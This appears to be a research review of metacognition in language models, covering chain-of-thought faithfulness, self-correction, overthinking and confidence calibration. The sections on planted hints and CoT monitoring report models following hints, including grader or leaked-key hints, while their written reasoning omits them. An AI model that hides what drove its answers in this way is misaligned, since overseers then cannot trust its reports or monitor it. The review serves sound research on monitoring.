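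Part of this loss may therefore come from the experiment's token limit. Pushkin and colleagues recovered a similar loss on GSM8K by asking the model to restate its answer as a single number. In another example, from the apartment task, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the closest choices fell from 42% to 6% with written steps, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues found that the model often failed to return any answer after deliberating.

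Format doesn't explain the losses on viewpoint questions, but lucky guesses may partly explain Qwen2.5 7B's loss. When answering directly, it got 90% right on one kind of yes-or-no question in English but almost none in most other languages, which suggests a habit rather than an understanding of space. If reasoning disrupted that habit, the score would fall without any loss of ability.

The DeepSeek result is an exception to the rule that written steps help mainly with mathematics and logic. Pan and colleagues suggest that the steps let the model work out one spatial relation before using it for the next. Native speakers of the eight languages in the study, at least three for each, attempted a sample of the questions without taking notes. They got none of the difficult viewpoint questions right, which the researchers attribute to the limits of working memory. The study varied only the prompts,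 not the models' built-in reasoning modes, so the gains and losses may differ when a model reasons by default.

### Reasoning for too long

Several model families now let users choose how much a model reasons. In the results Wani and colleagues collected, more reasoning usually raised accuracy, but with sharply diminishing returns.

| Model | Benchmark | Change in effort | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
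| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to extra high | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to extra high | +1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | Medium to extra high | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | −1.7 points |

The gain on MMLU-Pro took roughly six times as many tokens, judging by the published efficiency scores. The researchers suggest that once a model has solved a problem, further reasoning can introduce false alternatives or make the model lose track of the instructions, but they did not test this explanation. The losses are also small. On GPQA Diamond, the 1.7-point loss is about three of the 198 questions, which could easily be chance.

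*SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning can lower accuracy on much simpler tasks that involve the individual characters in a text. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate with reasoning turned off. Reasoning hurt it on tasks such as testing for palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with or without reasoning on the four easiest tasks. Both models could already do most of these tasks almost perfectly, so reasoning had little to add and could still go wrong. The paper attributes the harm to variation in how the model formats its answer after a long chain of thought. If that is right, a stricter way of collecting the final answer might remove the loss without shortening the reasoning.

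## Planted hints: whether the written reasoning reports how the answer was reached

A pupil who copies an answer from her neighbor can write correct working above it. The working shows how to solve the problem, but not how she got the answer. Similarly, a chain of thought may raise a model's accuracy and still leave out something that decided the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer.

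Faithfulness is relevant to metacognition because monitoring requires information about one's own processing. But accurate steps are weak evidence of monitoring. If a model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then adds 7, the calculation takes place in the text, so the two match without the model having to observe itself. An influence from outside the steps, such as a planted hint, is a better test because the model can complete its working without mentioning it.

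### Sample answers that were all "A"

Miles Turpin and colleagues planted such influences in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "A". In another, the prompt suggested an answer. The models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, shifted towards the favored option, but their explanations left out the bias, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

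The commentary *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the design relies on comparing similar prompts that differ in the biasing feature. If the answers change with the feature and no explanation mentions it, the explanations must have left out something that affected the answers. The comparison works only for a group of answers, because a model that picks "A" on one question might have picked it without the biasing feature.

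### Six hints for reasoning models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

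Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint, which only moved that answer to the top of the list, rarely changed the model's answer. The other five changed 10,276 answers. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods applied to the same texts.

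| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

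By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, and models with longer chains did not consistently acknowledge more or fewer hints.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' study. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. The score also depends on the method of judging. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The two methods can disagree if a model writes "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argues for B for other reasons. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues that a single percentage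 can't be an objective property of a model. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

Whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time on logic puzzles, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a model can usually find a proper argument for a correct answer without referring to the hint.

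Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched hint-following responses for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of the responses, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The search probably overstates how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint, because its terms included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear in any long chain of thought. The difference is still hard to dismiss for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which used the search terms in 93% of its chains and in none of its 819 answers.

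Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention planted hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models. They suspect that rewarding correct answers encourages faithful reasoning, but developers have published too little about how they train these models to confirm this.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

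A chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a network's computation is spread over many vectors, so any account in a few sentences must omit most of it. By the usual test, at least 80% of the chains from their three small models were unfaithful. They then sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 hint-following responses would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two Llama models.

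This supports their view less than it seems to. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses will mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). So the result shows that the model sometimes mentions the professor, but it doesn't show that a typical explanation is nearly complete. When the hint was a data tag or a black square next to the answer, extra tries hardly helped.

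Their other evidence is stronger. They separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning, and found that unmentioned hints worked partly through the reasoning. For example, a hint towards B might lead a model to think of more arguments for B. The written arguments would then be a cause of the answer, but the reader wouldn't learn why the model thought of those arguments and not others. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out the hint because sentences in a chain of thought usually help the model reach the answer, and naming the hint may not.

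The distinction matters less for metacognition, because a model that lists its actual arguments but omits what biased them has still failed to report an influence on its own reasoning.

### A user's emails and a dog's opinion

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. They asked questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added information about the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browsing history. They put this information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is text that software returns when a model looks something up.

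The researchers required the reasoning to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the cue. Every model stated this decision more often when the preference was in a summary than when the model had to infer it, and more often when the preference was in the user's message than in a tool result. The difference between user message and tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in unreported tailoring for seven of them and widened it for four.

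These rates may understate how well the models report real influences. Each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by coincidence, and the model would then have no influence to report. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without the cue.

A model can also report an influence without handling it well. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three small reasoning models that a professor, a friend or "my dog" thought a certain answer was right. They ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint and measured the change in the answer's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises the probability from 20% to about 40%, or from 50% to 73%.

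The professor had the most influence, but the dog had almost exactly as much as the friend. Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 shifted substantially towards the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source had an accuracy of 25% or zero. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and one that is never right is evidence against the answer it gives. One chain from Qwen contained the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." In that chain, the model openly reported the influence but failed at control, because it didn't discount a source it had good reason to ignore.

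### Clues that take some working out

A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything about it, but it may have to write more if using the hint takes several steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR reused three hints from Anthropic's earlier tests, and the tested models could understand each of them in a single forward pass.

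METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the second email, the target answer is 4 more than the pasta's original length, so the answer is 3 + 8 + 4 = 15. METR attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue rather than guessed.

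METR examined 21,272 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3 235B needed written reasoning to understand the clue. In just three of them, the model plausibly neither showed its working on the clue nor said that it was using one.

This standard allows a model to be wrong about where its numbers came from. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model can write that it saw 8 and 2 in a dream, multiply them, add 7 and answer 23, and it still meets the standard because its steps are written out. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues. The experiment is good evidence that necessary calculations appear in the text, as the workspace argument predicts, but much weaker evidence that models report the source of their answers. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet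 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) tested the same idea on 11 newer models, following an earlier study of Google's Gemini. Some hints stated a wrong answer directly. Others encoded it, for instance as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

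With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and did so more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. Outsiders see only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint. With coded hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed a hint usually wrote out the decoding. But the models followed few of the coded hints, perhaps because they couldn't decode them or didn't try, so there are few cases to judge.

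In another test with five kinds of coded hint, the models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it without writing. How often they left it out had little to do with whether they needed the written steps.

### A necessary chain with a missing factor

A model may need written reasoning to solve a problem and still omit from that reasoning a factor that affects its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using difficult medical diagnoses and four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it, so the model can't have already settled on its answer and written the reasoning to justify it.

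They then removed one detail about the patient and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. Suppose it is right in 50% of runs with the detail and in 40% without. Then at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of the correct answers with the detail depended on it, and faithful chains of thought should mention its influence at least that often.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that required reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. These influences may have been medically sound, but the written reasoning almost never mentioned them, so a doctor who read it would rarely have learned of them.

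Bürger and colleagues' explanation also accounts for METR's very different result. The models METR tested had to work through the clue step by step. A diagnosis may also take many steps, such as converting laboratory values, but the patient's sex can change the diagnosis in a single forward pass or slightly bias many passes. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to appear reliably in the text only if the model has to spend many consecutive forward passes on it, though they have not yet tested this.

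### The reasons people give

People also leave out what influenced them when they explain their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described many such cases in 1977. In the best known, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers mentioned the quality of the stockings, not their position. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation.

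As in Turpin's experiment, the position of an option influenced the choice, and the explanation didn't mention it. Yet the shoppers could presumably tell when they had forgotten a name or misread a sentence. People have metacognition even though they are often wrong about the causes of their choices, so a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't rule out metacognition either. The omission is evidence against one kind of self-knowledge, and researchers have to test other kinds separately, for example by asking models how confident they are.

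Unlike the shoppers, who explained their choice after making it, a model usually writes its chain of thought before it answers. Its written arguments can therefore affect the answer, even if they leave out what prompted them.

### Stated and revealed weights

Many decisions depend on several factors that count to different degrees, rather than on a single hidden cause. Someone choosing a home might say that price matters twice as much to her as having a garden, yet keep choosing the more expensive home with a garden. Researchers can use a series of such choices to estimate how much weight she actually gives each factor, then compare that with the weight she reports.

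In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer asked 436 people and several language models to choose between homes that differed in six features, then to report how much each feature had counted. GPT-4o's reported weights matched its choices significantly less well than people's did. Those of three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched their choices as well as people's did or better.

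A match can occur even if a model hasn't observed its own decisions. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people want in a home, so if GPT-5 makes typical choices and also describes typical preferences, the two will agree without any self-knowledge. A model could also work out its weights by rereading its choices if they are still in the context window, much as an outside observer would.

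*Self-Interpretability* (2025) ruled out both explanations for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It fine-tuned the models to make choices according to randomly generated weights, so general knowledge about people's preferences could not help. It then asked about the weights in a new conversation, where the models had no earlier choices to read. The models' reports still reflected the weights they had learned.

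Further training on examples of accurate reports made the models better at this, including for decisions the training had not covered. The correlation between their stated and actual weights was then roughly 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), about as high as in the most accurate group of people on record. The models must have drawn on something stored in their parameters, because their input contained neither their choices nor any reasoning about them. This is evidence of knowledge about their own decisions, but the experiment didn't test whether the models monitor a decision while making it.

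## Self-correction in models trained to reason

To correct its own mistake, a model has to detect it (monitoring) and then fix it (control). Language models were bad at this in 2023. The reasoning models that followed often write phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in their chains of thought, and researchers disagree about whether these phrases show metacognition or are only a way of writing.

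### Asking a model to look again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers without outside help. The model solved a problem, reviewed its solution for mistakes, and answered again with the review in its context. These are the results on GSM8K.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
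|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Every score except GPT-3.5's comes from only 200 problems, so GPT-4 Turbo's final loss is a difference of three answers. Llama 2's loss is far too large to be due to chance. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a single review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. The researchers tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised either model's score.

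Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model reviewed only wrong answers. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Guessing among the options not yet rejected would nearly match the CommonSenseQA score, reaching about 88% after two more tries, because each question has only five options. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model supplied only the control, since the monitoring was done with the answer key.

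Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. Telling the models to look for problems may also have led them to find some that didn't exist.

Even when criticism improves accuracy, the gain may come only from making more attempts. A debate among three copies of GPT-3.5, with nine responses per problem, raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

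### A reward for the right answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and made its weights and full chains of thought public. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes its training. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text, and used reinforcement learning to turn it into a preliminary version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek prompted the model to think before answering but didn't mention checking. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and correctly formatted output.

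The training method, GRPO, compares several solutions to the same problem. If solution i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four solutions, and only one is correct. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solution more likely and those of the others less likely. If solutions that include a second check are right more often, the model will learn to check more often, even though checking isn't rewarded directly. Training can also reinforce a useless habit that happens to appear in correct solutions.

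According to DeepSeek's January 2025 report, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also described an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had already written, often with words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

R1 was trained in more stages than R1-Zero. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on cleaner examples, including some of R1-Zero's chains that people had corrected, and then applied more reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered them, and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then started again from V3-Base, trained it on all 800,000, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. A "wait" in one of R1's chains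 may therefore be imitated from selected examples, so R1-Zero's behavior is better evidence of what the reward alone produces.

### One chain of thought, line by line

One of R1's chains is about how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. Seatings that differ only by a rotation count as the same. The right answer is 720. The three friends form a block, which makes six units with the other five people. These units can sit in a circle in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within their block.

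The table follows the main steps in the excerpts that Marjanović and colleagues print. They number each new attempt as a cycle.

| What R1 writes | What the line does |
|---|---|
| It will treat the friends as a single block | Directs: chooses a method |
| 120 × 6 = 720 | Computes, and stores 720 |
| "But is that all? Let me check." | Assesses, at least in form |
| "Alternatively", it could fix Pierre's seat (cycle 2) | Redirects to a second method |
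| 2 × 120 = 240 | Computes, and stores 240 |
| This "seems different from the previous answer of 720" | Assesses, by comparing two stored results |
| 240 again, and "which is correct?" (cycle 13) | Computes and assesses what it already has |
| Perhaps some other formula? "Wait, perhaps not." (cycle 18) | Redirects, then gives up the new idea |
| Fixing Pierre again, 2 × 2 × 120 = 480 (cycle 20) | Redirects, computes, and stores a third result |

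The second method also gives 720 when applied correctly. Pierre can sit at the left end of the block, in the middle or at the right end. For each position, the other two friends can sit in two orders and the remaining five people can sit in 120 orders, so the total is 3 × 2 × 120. R1 left out the factor of three and got 240.

The comparison of 240 with 720 is better evidence of monitoring than "But is that all?", which could follow any answer, right or wrong. The comparison would make no sense if the second method had also given 720. A researcher could test whether the doubt depends on the numbers by changing the 240 to 720 and checking whether R1 still expressed it. But R1 monitors only its text here, and its control is poor. It points out the conflict in the second cycle, but in the twentieth it is still producing new totals instead of looking for the step where its two methods diverge.

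### Monitoring or a learned style

R1 often seems to recheck its work out of habit, even when nothing suggests an error. One GSM8K problem asks how many bolts of fiber go into a robe that needs 2 blue bolts and "half that much" white fiber. R1 finds the answer, 3, and then reconsiders three times what "half that much" refers to, reaching the same conclusion each time.

Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination. They had GPT-4o divide 400 of R1's chains into stages and checked its labels by hand. R1 spent about the same time defining the problem across tasks, but the time it spent reconsidering its first solution varied widely. It often expressed confidence in a conclusion and then examined it again. The researchers conclude that R1's statements of confidence don't reflect genuine monitoring, though they base this on reading a fairly small number of chains.

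Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that V3-Base already wrote such reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning, presumably because its training text included many people thinking aloud about mathematics. The phrases' origin doesn't show what they do after reinforcement learning, since a reward can turn an imitated habit into a useful one.

The phrases also aren't necessary for good reasoning. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solves the same kinds of competition problems in short lines of algebra, without R1's repeated second attempts. When asked to add three values of a function, it wrote three calculations and their sum, 14/3. Alibaba's Qwen3 got the same answer but calculated everything at least twice.

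A more direct test is whether reflection turns wrong answers into right ones. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, and found that the models mostly confirmed that answer and rarely changed it. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, reflection also often has little effect on a model's confidence.

The best evidence that self-checking can work is that the reasoning models von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from inserted errors, so they can apparently detect some errors in the text and act on them. But several of them reasoned less after a paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, so how much they check seems to depend partly on the style of the preceding text. Much of their checking happens without any sign of an error.

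### Tracking the length of the reasoning

Marjanović and colleagues tested R1 on AIME problems with a limit on the number of reasoning tokens. R1 often went far over the limit, and the additional reasoning did not bring a proportional gain in accuracy. The researchers conclude that R1 can't monitor the length of its own reasoning.

Their test measures control as well as monitoring, because a model could detect that it had passed the limit and continue anyway. R1 had also not been trained to keep to a limit. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers and for keeping to a length stated in the prompt, and it learned to keep to that length. Marjanović and colleagues trained models in a similar way on a number puzzle. One model, given a limit of about 300 tokens, wrote that it had stayed within the limit. However, the models trained with limits were less accurate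 than the original model.

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for an estimate of progress inside two distilled versions of R1. These are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The researchers collected the vector h from the last layer at every token of the reasoning, and labeled it with the token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. They then fitted a single vector θ so that

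estimated progress = θ·h

This simple estimate was fairly accurate on problems not used to fit it, and a small neural network was no more accurate. The estimate often dropped when the model began solving the problem again by another method.

They then added a multiple of θ to h while the model was writing, which raised the estimate and shortened the reasoning. On the seating problem, the unmodified Qwen version was still going back and forth after 2,048 tokens, while the modified version answered 720 after 806 tokens. Under a limit of 512 tokens, the change raised the number of MATH problems Qwen solved from 36 to 100, largely because the model finished more often. With 2,048 tokens, the number rose only from 278 to 284, and for the smaller Llama version it fell from 112 to 102.

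Eisenstadt and colleagues interpret this as monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense. The monitoring claim is plausible, although the estimate could also reflect wording, since phrases like "so the answer is" tend to come late in a solution. The control claim is less secure because they changed the vector after the last attention layer, where it directly affects the next word and no other part of the network can use it. If θ only points towards words that tend to end a solution, adding it would shorten the reasoning even if the model never used an estimate of progress.

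The finding is consistent with R1's failure with token limits, because a model can carry information about how close it seems to be to an answer without being able to count tokens. The two studies also tested different models, and nobody appears to have looked for the same signal in the full R1.

### Deciding when to stop

Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning long after it has what it needs to answer. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the step where the correct answer first appeared in each chain. The median position was 33% of the way through for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that reasoning models used 5 to 20 times more computation on simple tasks without gaining accuracy. The extra computation was mainly due to checking too much and exploring too many alternatives.

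Some checking after the first correct answer is reasonable. The judge in such a study is looking for the correct answer, but the model has not yet determined which of its results is correct. A model with good monitoring would check more when the first result was doubtful.

Training may have encouraged overthinking. The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) points out that R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its benchmark scores rose, and that developers often treat longer responses as a sign of success. A reward that depends only on the final answer also doesn't favor shorter responses.

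*Stop Spinning Wheels* (2025) divides reasoning into three stages. The model first explores too little, then usually finds the answer, and finally tends to overthink. The best place to stop is at the end of the second stage, typically after the first complete pass through the problem. One way to find this point is to monitor the probability that the model assigns to the token that ends its reasoning. This suggests that the network contains some information about whether it has finished, even when it continues.

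*The termination circuit: how reasoning models stop thinking* traces the token that ends the reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B to a small group of layers near the end of the network. On most of the GSM8K problems it solves, the model settles on its answer about halfway through the chain. The author describes the layers as a "verification gate". Such a gate would let the model control when it stops reasoning, but a model that writes twice as much as it needs to reach its answer is not using the gate efficiently.

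### Prompts that ask for metacognition

Some researchers have written metacognition into the prompt instead of relying on training to produce it. Yuqing Wang and Yun Zhao's Metacognitive Prompting (2024) takes a model through five stages: understand the question, make a preliminary judgment, evaluate it critically, decide, and state its confidence. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) object that this method was tested mostly on language-comprehension tasks, which call for little monitoring. Their own prompt, based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking, has the model plan, monitor its steps as it carries out the plan, and evaluate the result.

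They compared both methods against simpler prompts on two models of 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, which is not a reasoning model, and Qwen3, which is one and ran with its reasoning mode on. CorrectBench tests whether a model can find and correct faulty reasoning.

| Prompt | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, CorrectBench | Qwen3, GSM8K | Qwen3, CorrectBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7% | 52.9% | 91.7% | 79.0% |
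| Step by step | 78.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| Metacognitive Prompting | 74.3% | 74.9% | 88.4% | 82.6% |
| Plan, monitor, evaluate | 69.6% | 68.1% | 91.7% | 82.6% |

Llama did worse on GSM8K the more structure the prompt imposed. Elenjical and colleagues suspect that a small model loses track of the mathematics while filling in the required phases. On CorrectBench, Llama scored 15 points higher with their prompt than with the standard one, which they present as a success, but it scored higher still with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Qwen3's scores changed little.

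In their strongest result, volunteers judged Qwen3's reasoning without knowing which prompt had produced it. The model recovered from 12 of its 24 errors with the three-phase prompt, compared with 7 of 43 with the simpler prompts combined. With the simpler prompts, it often wrote that something might be wrong but identified the actual mistake in only 12 of the 43 cases. R1 had similarly flagged its conflicting totals without finding the missing factor. The three-phase prompt's advantage over step-by-step prompting alone is uncertain, because the model made only 12 errors with step-by-step prompting and recovered from 3.

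Each model also decided in advance whether a question needed the full procedure, which works well only if the model can identify the questions that are hard for it. Llama classified many CorrectBench questions as easy because they were short, and its score fell from 68.1% to 57.3%.

*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) turns Flavell's theory of metacognition into a program. Llama 3.1 8B first rates a problem's difficulty d from 0 to 1. It then chooses one of 20 strategies and solves the problem with a limit of 400 + 400d tokens. Finally, it scores its solution on four criteria, including coherence and consistency. If the average is below 0.85, it tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

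On 659 GSM8K problems, this method got 75.4% right, compared with 68.4% and 67.1% for two methods that check a solution but don't assess the problem first. It took about 2 to 3 seconds longer per problem. Oh reports no result for a simple step-by-step prompt, but Pushkin and colleagues got 81.4% on GSM8K from the same model with "Let's think step by step". Although their set-up was different, the comparison makes it doubtful that the added monitoring was worth the extra time.

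Oh and Gobet (2025) set out the theory behind the method in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, which contains no experiments. They argue that checking comes too late if a model has begun with a bad strategy, and cite earlier work in which a poor start reduced performance by nearly 20%, with little recovery. That is a good reason to assess a problem before solving it, provided the assessment is accurate, but Oh's experiment doesn't measure the accuracy of Llama's difficulty ratings.

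### A second model in control

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model with 4 billion parameters to control the reasoning of a larger model. The controller reads the larger model's reasoning and intervenes at the ends of paragraphs. It can let the larger model continue, or tell it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. The larger model's weights never change. This design closely follows Nelson and Narens's division into a meta level and an object level.

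The researchers trained the controller with a version of GRPO. A wrong answer earns −1. A correct one earns

1 + 0.5 × (longest − own length) / (longest − shortest)

where the longest and shortest are the lengths of the correct solutions to the same problem. If these use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The controller therefore gains nothing by stopping early with a wrong answer.

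Before training, the controller prompted the larger model to be more concise at 87% of its decisions on the hardest MATH problems. After training, it let the model continue at 77% of these decisions. It also learned to end the reasoning more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

| Model under control | Average accuracy alone | With the controller | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
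| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |

Wen and colleagues trained the controller only with the first of these models, so it learned something that carries over to the others. The reductions in token use are large and consistent, while some of the changes in accuracy are small. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

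General ability was not enough to make a good controller. When GPT-5.6-Luna directed the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 76.4% on MATH and from 50% to 30% on AIME, because GPT-5.6-Luna stopped the smaller model's reasoning too early. The trained controller had learned from the results of its own interventions how much help such a model needs.

MetaCtrl is the clearest case here of monitoring that leads to useful control. But the controller has access only to the text, not to the vectors of the model it directs, so the process is closer to outside supervision than to a model detecting its own mistakes.

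## Confidence ratings and self-knowledge: the tests for metacognition

Confidence ratings are a more direct test of monitoring than phrases such as "wait, let me check". Researchers have a model answer a set of questions and rate its confidence in each answer, then compare the ratings with the answer key. If the model monitors its own work, its wrong answers should get lower ratings than its right ones.

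### Two models that are right 70% of the time

Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right and gives its confidence as 70% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but the ratings don't help anyone find the 30 mistakes. A second model also gets 70 right, but gives a confidence of 95% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew that its wrong answers get the lower rating could pick out all 30.

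Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The first model has an error of 0. The second has an error of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305, if each rating forms its own group.

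The other ability, metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here the first model scores 0.5, the same as random ratings, and the second scores 1, the maximum.

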